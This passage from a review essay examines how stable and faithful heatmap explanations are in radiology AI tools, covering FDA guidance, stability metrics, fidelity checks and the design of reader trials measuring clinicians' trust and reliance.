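The guidance they cite, on predetermined change control plans, is a poor source for the claim. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory affairs, the FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and added a section on version control. The FDA reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers the contents of a plan, how the FDA reviews it, labelling and quality system duties, and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance's title begins "Marketing submission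 recommendations", which suggests that it is advice to manufacturers and not a requirement.

A second FDA document, the January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, has a broader scope, but Elangovan and Ting don't cite it for this claim. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers the user interface, risks and data systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) also describes the draft's contents as recommendations. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's list of planned guidance.

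The record of cleared products is also evidence against a general requirement for explanations. The FDA cleared dozens of products without any explanation, including all those for bleeding in the brain, where a delay can be fatal. If the agency had demanded more explanation for higher risks, these tools should have been among the first to need it. The clearances predate the 2025 guidance, so they show only what the FDA accepted until then. But anyone who claims that the FDA now requires explanations should be able to cite the passage that says so. The evaluation framework by Lago and colleagues doesn't establish a requirement, because it is research by FDA staff and not agency guidance.

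Elangovan and Ting's proposal for regulators doesn't depend on this claim. They want manufacturers that advertise explanations to name the explanation method in their submissions, and to validate the explanations again if they change the method. They suggest specifying this in change control plans. That seems sensible, because an approved plan lets a manufacturer make the updates it covers without a new submission, so a plan that required only accuracy checks could let through a retrained network with very different heatmaps.

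*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* makes a similarly strong claim about Europe, that the European Union's AI Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. The claim appears in the background section of a study of clinicians' preferences that does not analyse the Act's wording, so it is weak evidence of what the law requires. Even if the claim is right, a tool could meet that requirement without explaining itself consistently, for example by showing a radiologist a different heatmap each time she opened the same case.

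### When an update changes the tool

Products change after they reach hospitals. The 104 products in McNamara and colleagues' database had 140 clearances between them, so at least some manufacturers had returned to the FDA with new versions. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that such updates can disturb users' decisions even when they make the AI more accurate.

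Hatherley's argument starts from how people learn to use a tool. After a few hundred cases, a radiologist has a rough idea of when the tool is right. She may know, for example, that it handles pneumonia well but mistakes old scars for tumours. An update can make this knowledge outdated. He cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted users' expectations and the combined performance of people and AI fell sharply, then recovered as the users adapted. In a hospital, patients would suffer from the worse performance until clinicians adapted.

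Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the old version of a tool reads 90 of 100 radiographs correctly. The new version corrects all ten of the old one's errors but makes six new ones, so it reads 94 correctly. Accuracy has improved, but C is 84/90, or about 0.93. The six new errors are on the kind of radiograph that the radiologist has learned to leave to the tool. Developers can train for higher compatibility, but this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy.

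Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", which occurs when even experts can't say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Because this definition requires a different output, it doesn't strictly cover an update that changes only the heatmap. The compatibility score, C, also misses such a change. Both versions of each network were right on every image that Elangovan and Ting analysed, so C would be exactly 1 however much the heatmaps had changed.

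The argument can also apply to explanations, though. Suppose our radiologist has noticed that the tool is usually right when the red patch lies inside the lung and usually wrong when it touches the shoulder, so she uses the heatmap to decide when to believe the score. If an update moves the patches without changing the scores, her rule stops working, and she may overrule correct calls or accept wrong ones. Her stated trust in the tool may not change. Wang and Yin's experiments could not have detected this effect, because participants never learned the right answers and so could not develop such a rule.

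A heatmap for the new version explains only what the tool does now, so it doesn't solve the problem. Hatherley considers an explanation that compares versions and shows why the tool diagnosed one thing last month and another today. It would still be an approximation, and it would give busy clinicians one more thing to read. Vendors could also publish an "update card" listing what had changed, but a general description may not help with a particular patient. Hatherley concludes that, until better solutions exist, models simple enough to understand directly may often be the best choice in high-stakes work.

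Doctors often accept unexplained changes from people, such as colleagues who change their minds or committees that revise clinical guidelines, so they might accept them from AI systems too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, while an AI system may behave differently after a minor update for reasons nobody can find, and may do so in far more cases than any one doctor sees. He also points out that people don't always tolerate such changes well. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment for health workers changed often and without clear reasons, which caused confusion and distrust among doctors. That is some evidence that unexplained change can reduce clinicians' trust, but those recommendations affected the doctors' own safety, and a heatmap that moves after an update may matter much less to them.

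## How to measure stability before deployment

Before any hospital installs an update, the vendor can test whether it changes the tool's heatmaps. The test needs archived images and both versions of the tool but no clinicians, so it costs far less than a reader study. The hard part is deciding which changes to make, how to score them and how much change to allow, and poor choices can make almost any explanation look stable.

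### The FDA researchers' framework

Lago and colleagues propose testing their four criteria for a good explanation in a fixed order: stability, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Developers can test the first three on images they already have. Only the last requires clinicians, so they don't spend time on explanations that have already failed an earlier test.

They demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detection network on fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius. It found these perfectly (AUC 1), so they made the task harder by testing it on lesions of 5 mm radius. They explained its output with Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main pattern in a network's feature maps, and Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the network one at a time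 to see how much each contributes.

In the stability test, the heatmaps of rotated images were turned back before being compared with the originals. One example is a 50-degree rotation, which no technician would produce by accident, so the shifts found when the radiation dose changed are more relevant to a hospital.

Ablation-CAM did better on plausibility because its maps matched the true lesions more closely. It also did better on fidelity, since hiding the region it marked as most important lowered the network's accuracy, whereas hiding Eigen-CAM's region had little effect. However, in one example presented as high fidelity, hiding the hottest region changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction unchanged. According to the paper, hiding the most important region should change the output, so an unchanged prediction is a bad sign even if the heatmap changes.

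The framework has no pass mark. Lago and colleagues say developers must define and justify a threshold for each application, since some tools may need high stability and others better fidelity. Screening methods for stability first could also eliminate useful ones. For example, when the model was right, radiologists in Wollek and colleagues' study found one method about as useful as another that was far more repeatable.

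### Truthfulness before plausibility

The Clinical XAI (explainable AI) Guidelines don't include stability among their five criteria, which are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness (fidelity), informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Plausibility is informative if explanations look reasonable when the AI is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, based the guidelines on a study of 30 neurosurgeons, pilot experiments and earlier literature. They tested 16 heatmap methods on two tasks and judged all of them inadequate for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

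FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in health care, has separate principles for robustness and explainability. A developer who treats them as separate tasks could show that the predictions are robust and the explanations are clear without checking whether the explanations are robust.

Jin and colleagues also disagree with the FDA researchers about the order of the tests. They want developers to establish truthfulness before plausibility, because selecting for plausibility may produce an explanation that looks convincing when the AI is wrong. For example, a heatmap that correctly highlights the metal token in Zech and colleagues' radiographs fails a plausibility test, so a developer following the FDA researchers' order might replace the explanation method and keep the faulty network. If the developer has already established that the heatmap is faithful, the same failure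 shows that the network is at fault. A developer who wants to find faults in the model should therefore test fidelity first.

### Defining the product and its purpose

The developer should first write down who will use the explanation and for what. If a heatmap is meant to direct a radiologist's attention, its position matters most. If a tool lists the features of a nodule, the order of the list may matter more.

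Grad-CAM maps depend on which layer of the network the software reads, how it smooths and enlarges the result, and how it assigns colours, so the name "Grad-CAM" alone does not fully describe an explanation method. Many programs rescale each map so that its highest value appears bright red, which makes a map with very low values look as striking as one with high values. The test should use the maps that the product will display, because radiologists will never see the raw values.

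For a vision-language model, the question is also part of the method. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, says that asking about a pneumothorax and asking about rib fractures produce different heatmaps for the same radiograph. A user would want this, but it means the tester has to keep the question fixed while changing the image.

### Choosing realistic changes

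The changes should be ones that happen in the hospitals where the tool will run. The table lists the main ones and a complication for each.

| Change | How to get pairs to compare | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose | Simulate extra noise, or use synthetic images | A very low dose can hide the disease |
| Positioning | Shift and rotate images slightly | The maps need realigning afterwards |
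| Compression | Save files at the hospital's own settings | Heavy compression can change the prediction |
| Scanner | Find patients whom two machines scanned | The disease may change between scans |
| Repeat scan | Collect archived repeats taken minutes apart | The first image is often of poor quality |
| Retraining | Train several networks from different random starts | The networks may use different evidence |

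Real repeat images are better evidence of stability than simulated ones. Rotating a digital radiograph turns the whole picture, but when a patient leans to one side, the shadows of the ribs and heart also move relative to the lungs. A department can use records of past repeats to find out how large the changes usually are. If nearly all of its repeats differ by less than five degrees, a test at 50 degrees is a poor guide to stability in daily work.

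Before altering anything, the tester should explain each unaltered image twice to measure run-to-run variation.

The images used to measure stability should come from more than one hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings that could be compared. The average over all findings showed no clear shift because the mix of findings differed between the hospitals. A vendor that reported only this average could have missed the change.

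### Checking that the prediction held

Nauta and colleagues' condition is that the model respond to both images in nearly the same way. To apply it, the tester should check that the two scores fall on the same side of the tool's cut-off and differ by less than a margin set in advance, such as 0.05.

A stable AUC is not enough to show that a model is stable, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network still ranked radiographs with oedema (fluid in the lungs) well when tested at Stanford, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the cut-off chosen on NIH images, its sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Stable accuracy can also mislead, because new errors may be offset by predictions that were previously wrong and are now correct.

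Heatmaps may also stay the same when the answer changes. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examined pairs of scans for which a medical vision-language model answered wrongly on the scan without contrast agent and correctly on the scan with it. The model's attention maps, which show how strongly it weighted each part of the image while writing its answer, were very similar for both scans. Anyone who compared only the maps would have called the model stable. The study selected pairs in which the answer changed this way, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

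The tester should also report the excluded pairs. Suppose the prediction changes in 150 of 1,000 pairs and the heatmaps are steady in the other 850. Reporting only those 850 would leave out the more serious problem, that 15% of the predictions changed. The tester can avoid this by recording the change in score and the change in heatmap for every pair, which are the two quantities in Zhang and colleagues' prediction–saliency correlation.

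### Scores that compare two maps

Let h and h′ be the heatmaps of the original and altered images, after any realignment. The structural similarity index is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average heat in a small window of each map, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and κ is the covariance, which measures how much the two maps rise and fall together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Software calculates the index for many windows and averages the results. Where both maps are blank, every term except the constants is zero, so the window scores 1. If two maps are blank over the same 80% of the image and have nothing in common elsewhere, the SSIM is still about 0.8.

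To calculate intersection over union, the tester marks the set A of pixels whose heat is at least a fraction t of the map's maximum, then does the same for the second map to get A′:

IoU(t) = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

IoU depends on the threshold t. Because t is a fraction of each map's maximum, a single very hot pixel can shrink the marked area. IoU also doesn't measure how the heat is distributed inside that area. Broad maps overlap more by chance. If two maps each mark a fraction p of the image's pixels at random, their expected IoU is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 0.1 and 0.33 when p is 0.5.

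Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. Every pixel counts equally, so reshuffling faint heat in the background can lower the score even if the red patch hasn't moved. This form of the equation also assumes that no two pixels are tied. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which creates many ties, so the tester needs a version that handles them.

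The centre of mass is the average position of the heat, and its movement gives a distance:

c = Σ hᵢxᵢ / Σ hᵢ, shift = ‖c − c′‖

where xᵢ is the position of pixel i and hᵢ is its heat. Radiologists can understand a shift in millimetres more easily than an SSIM, and in Ghorbani and colleagues' tests it matched visible change best. It fails when there are several hot spots. If both lower lobes are equally hot, the centre lies between the lungs, near the heart. A second map with one spot on the heart could have the same centre, so the shift would be zero although every hot spot had moved.

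### Scores for the worst case

The other three measures use the largest change in the explanation across many slightly altered images. Φ(x) is the explanation of image x, and x′ is an altered version of that image. Low values mean high stability.

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the image changes by no more than r:

max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, for ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This score depends on the map's units. Multiplying every value in the map by ten makes the score ten times worse, even if the coloured picture on the screen is identical.

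The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the image:

max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The score divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the image, so an altered image that differs by 0.5 and changes the heatmap by 2 scores 4. The usual pixel-by-pixel measure of image distance works for faint noise but not for movement. Shifting a radiograph sideways by two pixels changes thousands of pixel values, especially along the ribs. This makes the denominator large, so a heatmap that jumps to the other lung may look stable.

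Relative input stability uses proportional changes and counts only altered images that keep the same predicted class:

max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator above zero. A related measure, relative output stability, replaces the change in the image with the change in the model's raw output. Both measures remove the problem of units, but they are unreliable where the map's values are near zero. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%, and a value of exactly zero makes the division impossible unless the tester adds a small constant.

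In practice, testers can't find the true maximum for a deep network. They try perhaps 50 altered images and keep the worst result, so a longer search could find a worse one. These scores are useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, but they are hard to relate to anything a radiologist would see.

### Correcting for chance

The averaged box that Arun and colleagues applied to every radiograph would get a perfect score on all seven measures. Its SSIM, IoU and rank correlation would be 1, its centre of mass would not move, and its worst-case scores would be zero.

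Written answers can also be stable without depending on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a language model given only text. Masking an irrelevant corner of the radiograph never changed its answers, so it scored 100% on stability, while one human reader scored 93.8%. The text-only model was right in 83.8% of 80 cases, but it scored 0% on a measure of whether its answers depended on the relevant part of the image.

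One remedy is to compare the maps of different patients as well. Let W be the average similarity between two maps of the same patient, and B the average similarity between maps of different patients with the same finding. The corrected score is

(W − B) / (1 − B)

This is the share of the possible improvement over B that the method achieves. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two methods have these SSIM scores:

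| | Same patient (W) | Different patients (B) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 |
| Method 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35/0.80 = 0.44 |

Most of Method 1's similarity has nothing to do with the individual patient, so the method looks more stable only before the correction. For the averaged box, W and B are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0, which the tester should count as a failure.

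The correction can be too harsh if all the patients have pneumonia in the same lobe, because good maps of different patients would then look alike. The test set should therefore include disease in varied places.

A study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted for the 2026 medical imaging conference MICCAI, found that chance agreement is a problem. It compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. On typical cases, the heatmaps located disease no better than simple anatomical templates made from averaged data, according to the Russian news article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, showed localisation that clearly depended on the image, but only on atypical cases. The study did not measure stability, but heatmaps that resemble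 a template will also resemble each other, which would raise both W and B.

Other researchers have used different controls for chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared medical vision-language models' attention with boxes drawn by radiologists, and with the same boxes shifted or placed at random. Overlap with the original boxes was never greater than overlap with the moved ones. Chapagai and colleagues used what they call enrichment, the share of a map's heat inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills half the image and holds 75% of the heat, enrichment is 1.5, while evenly spread heat gives 1. The convolutional network's median was between 1.55 and 1.67, but the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were close to even, with medians between 0.98 and 1.21.

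### Testing fidelity

A high corrected score shows that the map depends on the patient's image, but not that it depends on what the network learned. Software with no network that outlined the brightest parts of every radiograph would also give stable maps that differed between patients.

Explanation maps can be stable across repeat images without depending on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check tests for this by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and generating the maps again. A good method gives similar maps for repeat images and very different maps after randomisation. If the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps is 0.90 for repeat images and 0.85 after randomisation, the stability probably comes from the image rather than from what the model learned.

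Grad-CAM passed this check on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested. After they randomised only the final classification layer, the average rank correlation with the original maps was 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer. But passing is only weak evidence that a method explains a network well. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with those of two other methods, with rank correlations of enrichment between 0.079 and 0.222, and Chapagai and colleagues call Grad-CAM a weak explainer for that network.

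Hiding the heatmap's hottest region is a more direct test, provided the tester also hides a random region of the same size for comparison, because a grey square anywhere in the image may disturb the network. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the image patch by patch to find which regions changed each answer when hidden. They reasoned that a heatmap can be faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on those regions. None of the vision-language models they tested met both conditions.

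An explanation can pass all these tests and still fail to warn of errors. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, by Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), notes that hospital teams increasingly inspect heatmaps when they validate chest X-ray tools, and that a plausible heatmap can accompany an incorrect prediction. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much a heatmap adds to the model's own confidence as a warning. Across 303,768 decisions per model, adding enrichment improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC, and it made detection worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was misleading at the other. A vendor whose heatmaps are stable and faithful still has no grounds to advertise them as an error detector.

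### Setting a limit

Radiologists also differ when they mark disease, and it would be odd to hold software to a standard that experts don't meet. Harvard Medical School reports that Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with human experts across ten conditions. They also released the experts' outlines as a public dataset, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*.

Chapagai and colleagues' Stanford test appears to use the same benchmark. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map did so for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. A developer could reasonably aim for about 89% on this test rather than 100%.

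These figures concern plausibility, so a developer can't use them directly as a limit on stability. The developer could instead ask several radiologists to outline the same findings and measure how well the outlines agree. If the outlines had an average IoU of 0.60 for pneumonia, requiring 0.90 between heatmaps of repeat images would be hard to justify clinically.

Even agreement between two radiologists may be too lenient a standard. Two radiologists can reasonably disagree about where a hazy opacity ends, but a stability test compares two explanations from the same tool for the same patient. The closest human equivalent is one radiologist outlining the same image twice, a few weeks apart, and those outlines would probably agree better than outlines by two different radiologists.

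The limit should also vary by finding. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps peaked inside the reference box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to locate, whereas pleural thickening can be a thin line at the edge of the lung.

A strict overlap requirement might favour the wrong product. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* argues that IoU is the wrong measure for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right anatomical region without tracing the lesion's border. The report comes from a vendor with an interest in that conclusion, but the Hyderabad study gives it some support. MAIRA-2 overlapped best with the marked regions, yet the study's two radiologists rated MedGemma higher, The New Indian Express reports. The researchers suggested that radiologists may also want to see the area around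 an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends.

For many tools, a limit in clinical terms would make more sense. The developer could count how often the hottest point moves to a different lobe or organ between two images of the same patient. Suppose this happens in 10 of 200 pairs, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%, so the developer can conclude that the tool meets a 10% limit, but not that it meets a 5% limit. Small tests can't support strict limits, since it takes about 300 pairs to show that the true rate is below 1%, even with no failures. The developer should choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to justify whatever rate the test found.

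### Reporting the result

Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard for each explanation method. The descriptive part lists the method and software, the explanation's intended users and task, known limitations and failure cases, and how the developer validated the method. The quantitative part gives the results for the four criteria.

The card should report stability separately for each kind of change and each finding. An average SSIM of 0.90 could mean that every map changed slightly, or that 90 of 100 maps stayed identical and the other ten had nothing in common with the originals. Radiologists would notice the ten, so the card should include the worst results. A vendor that offers two explanation methods should report full results for both, because Elangovan and Ting's measure, the variance between methods, can be zero when both are equally bad.

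The card should also list the version numbers of the network and the explanation software, and the vendor should repeat the tests when either changes. An entry for our pneumonia tool might read: "Repeat radiographs, 212 pairs; prediction changed in 12; of the other 200, the hottest point moved to another lobe or organ in 10; SSIM 0.55 within patients, 0.20 between patients and 0.15 after randomisation." A hospital physicist could check such an entry against a sample of the hospital's own repeat images.

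## How to test whether instability changes clinicians' decisions

A developer may know that a heatmap's hottest point moves to another lobe in 5% of repeat radiographs but not know how radiologists will react. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups of radiologists the same cases and AI findings, but show one group stable heatmaps and the other unstable ones. This experiment is missing from the literature, but studies of lay users and physicians have already used most of its parts.

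### Two groups with the same AI

For example, a test of our pneumonia tool could use 40 patients whom a technician radiographed twice within minutes, usually because the first image was tilted. CT scans or an expert panel have established which patients had pneumonia. The tool gives both images of each patient the same finding and nearly the same score. Its finding is correct for 32 patients and wrong for eight.

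In the stable arm, the heatmap highlights the same place on both images. In the unstable arm, it moves in half the cases: 16 of the 32 that the AI gets right and 4 of the 8 that it gets wrong. Keeping these proportions equal prevents readers from using the heatmap's movement to judge whether the finding is right. The other 20 cases look the same in both arms. If readers in the unstable arm also follow the AI less often in these cases than readers in the stable arm do, their distrust has spread from the cases in which the heatmap moved. The cases in which it moves should vary between readers, so that the difficulty of particular cases doesn't distort this comparison.

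Each reader records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output and a final one afterwards. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used this order with crowd workers who predicted people's incomes. People who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so the results would apply best to tools that radiologists consult after their own reading.

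Each radiologist should read with only one kind of heatmap, stable or unstable, throughout the study. The study would need fewer radiologists if each read with both kinds, but one who has seen unstable heatmaps will probably keep looking for instability in the stable ones.

An experiment that shows clinicians each patient's image once, with one heatmap, can't test whether instability changes their decisions, because the stable and unstable arms look alike to them. If researchers made the arms look different by using worse heatmaps in one of them, they would be testing the effect of plausibility instead.

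### Keeping plausibility equal

If a heatmap jumps from the lung to the shoulder, a radiologist may object to the shoulder rather than the jump. To separate the two, researchers could prepare two heatmaps for each case, A and B, and have other radiologists confirm that both look equally sensible when shown alone. For a patient with hazy areas in two lobes, A might highlight one lobe and B the other. In the cases where the heatmap moves, readers would see them in these orders:

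| Group | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable arm, half the readers | A | A |
| Stable arm, other half | B | B |
| Unstable arm, half the readers | A | B |
| Unstable arm, other half | B | A |

Each heatmap appears equally often in each position in both arms, so average plausibility is equal between the arms even if A is slightly more convincing than B.

The heatmaps should come from real networks. Wang and Yin got their different reasons by retraining on different samples of data. Researchers could do the same with several pneumonia networks and keep only the cases on which all of them agree.

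This design excludes the worst jumps, such as one from the lung to the shoulder, because a heatmap of the shoulder is never as plausible as one of the lung. To study those, researchers could compare a heatmap that moves from the lung to the shoulder with one that highlights the shoulder both times. If readers disliked the two equally, they would be reacting to the implausible location rather than the instability.

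### Making the change visible

The clearest test is to show radiologists repeat radiographs side by side, since both heatmaps are on the screen and the patient's lungs haven't changed. If radiologists don't react when the heatmap has moved between the two images, they are unlikely to react when they have to remember the earlier one.

Testing with follow-up scans would be closer to daily work, since radiologists often compare a new image with an old one. Researchers would have to choose patients whose disease had stayed the same, such as people with a lung nodule that hadn't grown in a year. Instability would probably affect decisions less in this test, because a radiologist may assume that the heatmap moved for a medical reason.

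Researchers could also update the tool halfway through the session, keeping its findings the same but changing the heatmaps in one arm. A few earlier patients would reappear so that readers could compare versions. Researchers should tell only half the readers about the update, since Wang and Yin's participants seemed to take an announced change as a sign of improvement.

Such an update has to be in the protocol. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) present DECIDE-AI, a checklist that 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop for small, early studies in live care. They accept changes to the AI during those studies if researchers make them safely and report them openly. In a comparative trial, unplanned changes can make the results impossible to interpret, so everything except the planned update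 should stay frozen.

Vasey and colleagues also point out that users adjust their trust as they gain experience, which affects when a trial should start collecting data. Readers could begin with 20 practice cases in which the heatmaps are steady and they see the correct diagnosis after each answer. They would then have some expectation of steady heatmaps before seeing one move. Researchers should wait until the end to ask whether readers noticed any movement, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for it.

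### Following right and wrong advice

The main outcomes are how often readers follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. A trial should report both how often final answers match the AI's and how often readers who first disagreed switch to its answer, as Zhang and colleagues did. Switching is the stricter measure of reliance, but the match rate is more precise because it uses every case.

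Diagnostic accuracy depends on both rates and on how often the AI is wrong. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient has pneumonia, the change in accuracy is

change = e × w − (1 − e) × c

where e is the share of findings that are wrong, w is the fall in following wrong advice and c is the fall in following right advice. In the illustrative trial, e is 0.2. If w is 10 percentage points and c is 2.5, the change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0, so the gain and the loss cancel out. In a hospital where the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by about 1.9 points. Overall accuracy in the trial could therefore mislead a hospital, which should apply the formula to its own error rate. It should also look at missed pneumonias and false alarms separately, since they harm patients in different ways.

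Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the reader has a better answer. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's first experiment, 72 people who averaged 65% accuracy by themselves worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those shown the AI's confidence in each prediction followed it more when its confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. A likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the people and the AI. Some of the eight wrong findings should therefore be on cases that most radiologists would get right without AI. But if all eight were on such cases, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of doubting the tool.

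Reading time matters because an unstable heatmap might make radiologists check more. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which one complex kind of explanation took people 140% longer to use, while ordinary heatmaps made no difference to time. An extra ten seconds on each of 100 radiographs adds about 17 minutes to a radiologist's day. Researchers can't tell from reading time alone whether she spent those seconds finding an error or trying to interpret the heatmap.

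Researchers could measure readers' willingness to keep using the tool by hiding its output for ten extra cases at the end and letting readers click to see it. Clicking takes a little effort, so it is better evidence than a stated intention on a questionnaire. A separate button for the heatmap would show whether readers had stopped using the tool altogether or only its explanations.

### Why stated trust alone misleads

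DECIDE-AI has no item on users' trust because its experts knew of no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. They left out interpretability for a similar reason. Vasey and colleagues say both still matter and need better measures.

Researchers can measure trust with validated questionnaires. The Trust in Automation Scale has 12 items, too many to ask repeatedly during a reading session, but it also has a validated three-item version. A newer questionnaire on AI-generated health advice scores trust and distrust separately and is more closely associated with reliance than general trust scales are. Its developers validated it with 385 people in the UK who had received such advice, so it would need testing with radiologists.

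The separate score for distrust could be useful here. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) argues that low trust may not be the same as high distrust. A radiologist might expect the tool to help her and still watch closely for mistakes, which would be both high trust and high distrust. If moving heatmaps made her more watchful, a single trust score might not show it. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence for treating the two as separate, which is a reason to measure both.

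Even a good questionnaire can't show whether lost trust was deserved. If average trust is 5.2 out of 7 in the stable arm and 4.6 in the unstable arm, the radiologists in the unstable arm may have rejected sound findings, caught more false ones, or done neither. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy relied on behaviour because earlier work suggested that stated trust may not predict it. Questionnaires should at least ask about the finding and the heatmap separately. Otherwise, a radiologist who has stopped believing only the heatmap can only report distrust of the whole tool.

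### What each result would mean

The table compares the unstable arm with the stable arm.

| Stated trust | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less | Same | Instability cost trust and made decisions worse, as the usual claim predicts |
| Lower | Same | Less | Trust fell and decisions improved, so restoring trust could do harm |
| Lower | Less | Less | Readers withdrew from the AI in general, and the net effect depends on its error rate |
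| Lower | Same | Same | Readers disliked the instability but decided as before |
| Same | Less | Same or less | Instability changed decisions in a way the questionnaire missed |
| Same | Same | Same, and readers noticed | Visible instability of this kind had little effect |
| Same | Same | Same, and few noticed | The reaction to noticed instability is still unknown |

The second row is the best result in the table for patients, though a vendor might treat it as bad news because its customers like the product less. It could happen if an unstable heatmap made radiologists look at the image again, since a second look is more likely to overturn a wrong finding than a right one.

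A trial shows that clinicians make the same decisions with stable and unstable explanations only if the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter. A trial with 15 readers per arm would probably find no significant difference on any outcome, and a vendor could present that result as proof that stability is unimportant.

### How many readers

Physicians who got wrong advice in the ChestAId experiment diagnosed only about a quarter of those cases correctly, so 75% is a reasonable guess at how often readers follow wrong advice when heatmaps are stable. As an illustration, assume that instability lowers this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

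n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325

independent decisions. But decisions by the same radiologist aren't independent, because some people follow the AI more than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation comes from such differences between readers. If it is 0.1 and each reader sees eight wrong findings, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 553. That is 70 readers per arm, or 140 altogether, which is between the sizes of the GPT-4 and ChestAId experiments.

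The number of readers needed depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.3, the trial would need 127 readers per arm. Showing each reader 16 wrong findings instead of eight would reduce the 70 readers only to 51.

The calculation also assumes that instability has the same effect in every case. Suppose instead that the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If everyone reads the same eight wrong findings, the chance of detecting the average drop falls from 80% to about 50%. If each reader gets eight from a pool of 40, the chance is about 73%.

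With 70 readers per arm, researchers could reliably detect a drop of about five or six points from a 90% rate of following correct advice. They could easily miss a drop of 2.5 points, which is enough to cancel the gain from rejecting wrong advice. For stated trust, they could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the size of the effects in Wang and Yin's loan experiments. Measuring trust after the practice cases and comparing changes from that baseline would let them detect somewhat smaller differences.

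AI trials in general also have reporting guidelines. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including how people interacted with the AI and what happened when errors occurred, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains. Following a reporting guideline makes a weak study easier to recognise but doesn't make a study good, a limit Vasey and colleagues acknowledge for their own guideline.

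### A silent run on live cases

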